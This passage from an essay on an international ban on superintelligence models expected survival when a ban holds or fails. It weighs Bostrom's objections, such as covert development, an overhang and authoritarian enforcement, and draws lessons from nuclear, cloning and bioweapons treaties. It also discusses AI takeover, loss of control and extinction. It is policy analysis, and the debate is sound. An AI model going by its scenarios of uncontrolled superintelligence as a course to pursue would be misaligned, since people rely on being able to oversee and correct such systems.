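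The expected outcome of a ban depends heavily on how it fails. Suppose that launching now carries an 80 percent risk, and that research during the ban would lower this to 40 percent for a careful developer, but a covert project would ignore most of the research and face 90 percent. If every failure ends in a covert launch, people can expect 107 years, compared with 280 from launching now. If half the failures come with enough warning for a careful developer to launch first, the average risk is 65 percent and people can expect 340 years. A ban should therefore come with a plan for what to do when it starts to fail, including a well-prepared project that could take over.

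The comparison overstates the case for launching now if no careful developer is able to launch. Racing companies might launch at a 90 percent risk when a patient one could have reduced it to 80. A later launch would then need a risk below 86 percent, instead of below 71, to be the better option for people alive now.

If a launch after the ban fails would be exactly as dangerous as one today, the ban is still better than launching now whenever the risk of extinction is above 97.1 percent, the same threshold as for a ban that holds. At 99 percent, people could expect to live about 23 more years under a ban that might fail, compared with 14 if they launch now and 40 if the ban held for good. But if the ban's failure meant certain extinction, they could expect only 13 years, and the ban would be worth having only if a launch today were more than 99 percent likely to kill everyone.

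Assuming a steady failure rate is probably too optimistic for a long ban. If the chance of failure starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every three years, the ban has a 67 percent chance of lasting ten years, slightly better than in the steady case, but only about a 1 percent chance of lasting twenty. Falling computing needs could easily produce this pattern. Governments could then learn very little from a few years without failure about whether the ban would hold for decades.

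### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several of them would make the eventual launch less careful, the outcome that does the most damage in the calculation above.

One risk of a ban is that dangerous work continues in secret, or moves to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. Supporters can reply that a covert project would probably progress more slowly than an open race would have, because it could not advertise for staff or buy chips openly. Any employee who feared extinction might also report it. This reply is good for the first few years of a ban, but weaker once training needs few people and few chips.

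In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that open competition is also dangerous. A country that races might be overtaken anyway, provoke a war, or win and lose control of the AI it builds. They add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so rivals could misjudge who is ahead. Under a ban, a government that cannot measure a rival's AI may suspect cheating where there is none. Bostrom warns that accusations of cheating could themselves lead to conflict. A treaty that permits airstrikes on data centres would make such accusations more dangerous.

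Bostrom also worries that if a ban exempted national security work, development would move from companies to the armed forces, where there is more interest in destructive uses and less public oversight. The best answer is to allow no such exemption, and he agrees that an international agreement with effective verification might avoid the problem. Scher and colleagues' proposal covers military data centres. However, foreign inspectors might get less access to the most sensitive sites and have to rely more on automatic monitoring, so cheating would be most likely there.

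Bostrom shares the worry about an overhang, which could make a pause dangerous to end. The draft's restrictions on chip design and training research would keep the overhang small, and the Executive Council could cap the number of chips made each year. These restrictions are the part of the plan that critics dislike most, but they are also its best protection against a dangerous end to the ban. A ban that stopped large training runs but allowed research to continue would be easier to accept, but lifting it would be more dangerous because the overhang would be larger.

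Bostrom adds that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce dangerous abilities, and that every year without a pause puts more chips into more hands. I find their answer more convincing on the chips than on the politics, because people who have lived through a pointless pause could well refuse a necessary one later.

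### Authoritarian risk

The most serious objection is that enforcing the ban could push the world towards totalitarian rule, as Bostrom fears. Governments would register computing power, monitor researchers and restrict what they publish, and they would keep these powers for as long as the ban lasted.

Scher and colleagues admit that officials could misuse these powers but think the present course is far more dangerous. They argue that a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If it were aligned, one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history, perhaps with no way to ever remove them. A ban would prevent this and give people time to build better institutions. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control, and they note that governments already inspect nuclear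 plants and restrict nuclear research.

Their argument is strongest for someone who thinks alignment is achievable, because a few people can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time. If they are right, the usual result of racing is extinction, and the fear of dictatorship adds little to their case. A superintelligence could also make one group's power permanent quickly, whereas surveillance under a ban would grow slowly and people could still resist it. That favours the ban for the first decade or so.

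The comparison with nuclear inspection supports the ban less as the computing power needed to build superintelligence falls. Inspecting a few hundred data centres is much like inspecting nuclear plants. But if ordinary computers became dangerous, enforcing the ban would mean watching what people do at home, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable even if it were possible. They use this to argue for restricting research early. It is also a reason to decide in advance how much surveillance would be too much, since officials who have already spent twenty years enforcing a ban are poorly placed to judge that.

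Another concern is that the draft gives the final say to two governments, one of them a one-party state, and other members cannot overrule them. This may be the only arrangement the United States and China would accept, but it offers everyone else little protection.

Bostrom's preferred kind of pause avoids most of these dangers. A developer with a lead over its rivals would use that lead to do extra safety work, without new laws or inspectors, and the pause would end when a rival caught up. He notes that current leads are only a few months. Such a pause is useful if a few months of work would make the system safe, but it can't replace a ban if that work would take decades.

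### What earlier bans made visible

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for a ban on superintelligence. It took effect in 1970, has had no end date since 1995, and has 191 members. International inspectors monitor more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals. They can do this because a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce without large and distinctive plants. For now, AI chips are also hard to produce without such plants.

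Most experts credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. Even so, India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested their first weapons after it took effect, a rate of about one new nuclear power every 19 years. That is close to the 5 percent leak in the example, though the comparison is rough because India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. These failures did not end humanity, but a single failure of a treaty on superintelligence might. Such a failure could also come early, since India first tested a weapon only four years after the nuclear treaty took effect.

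Negotiators have sometimes banned only what they could detect. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space, but left out underground tests because they were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. An AI treaty could likewise start with the largest training runs, as the draft's staged plan does. But AI training, unlike underground testing, becomes easier to hide every year.

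A treaty with no end date can still end. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles for an unlimited period and to let each other inspect the sites. The US withdrew 32 years later, in 2019, citing Russian violations. A ban on superintelligence that lasted as long would be a good result if researchers needed 30 years to solve alignment, but its end would be a disaster if they needed 50.

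The restraint on human reproductive cloning probably owes more to a lack of demand than to enforcement, which makes it a less hopeful precedent than it first appears. Many countries forbid it, no international inspectors look for it, and nobody has produced a confirmed cloned child. But few people want one, the procedure would be dangerous, and there is little money or power to be gained. Governments and companies have very strong reasons to want superintelligence, unless they come to believe that it would kill them too.

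The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A laboratory that develops vaccines can look much like one that develops weapons, and the work needs neither rare materials nor huge buildings. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. A ban on superintelligence would at first be easier to monitor, more like a nuclear treaty, because training would need large sites that satellites can see. As training needed fewer chips, violations would become harder to detect, as they are with biological weapons.
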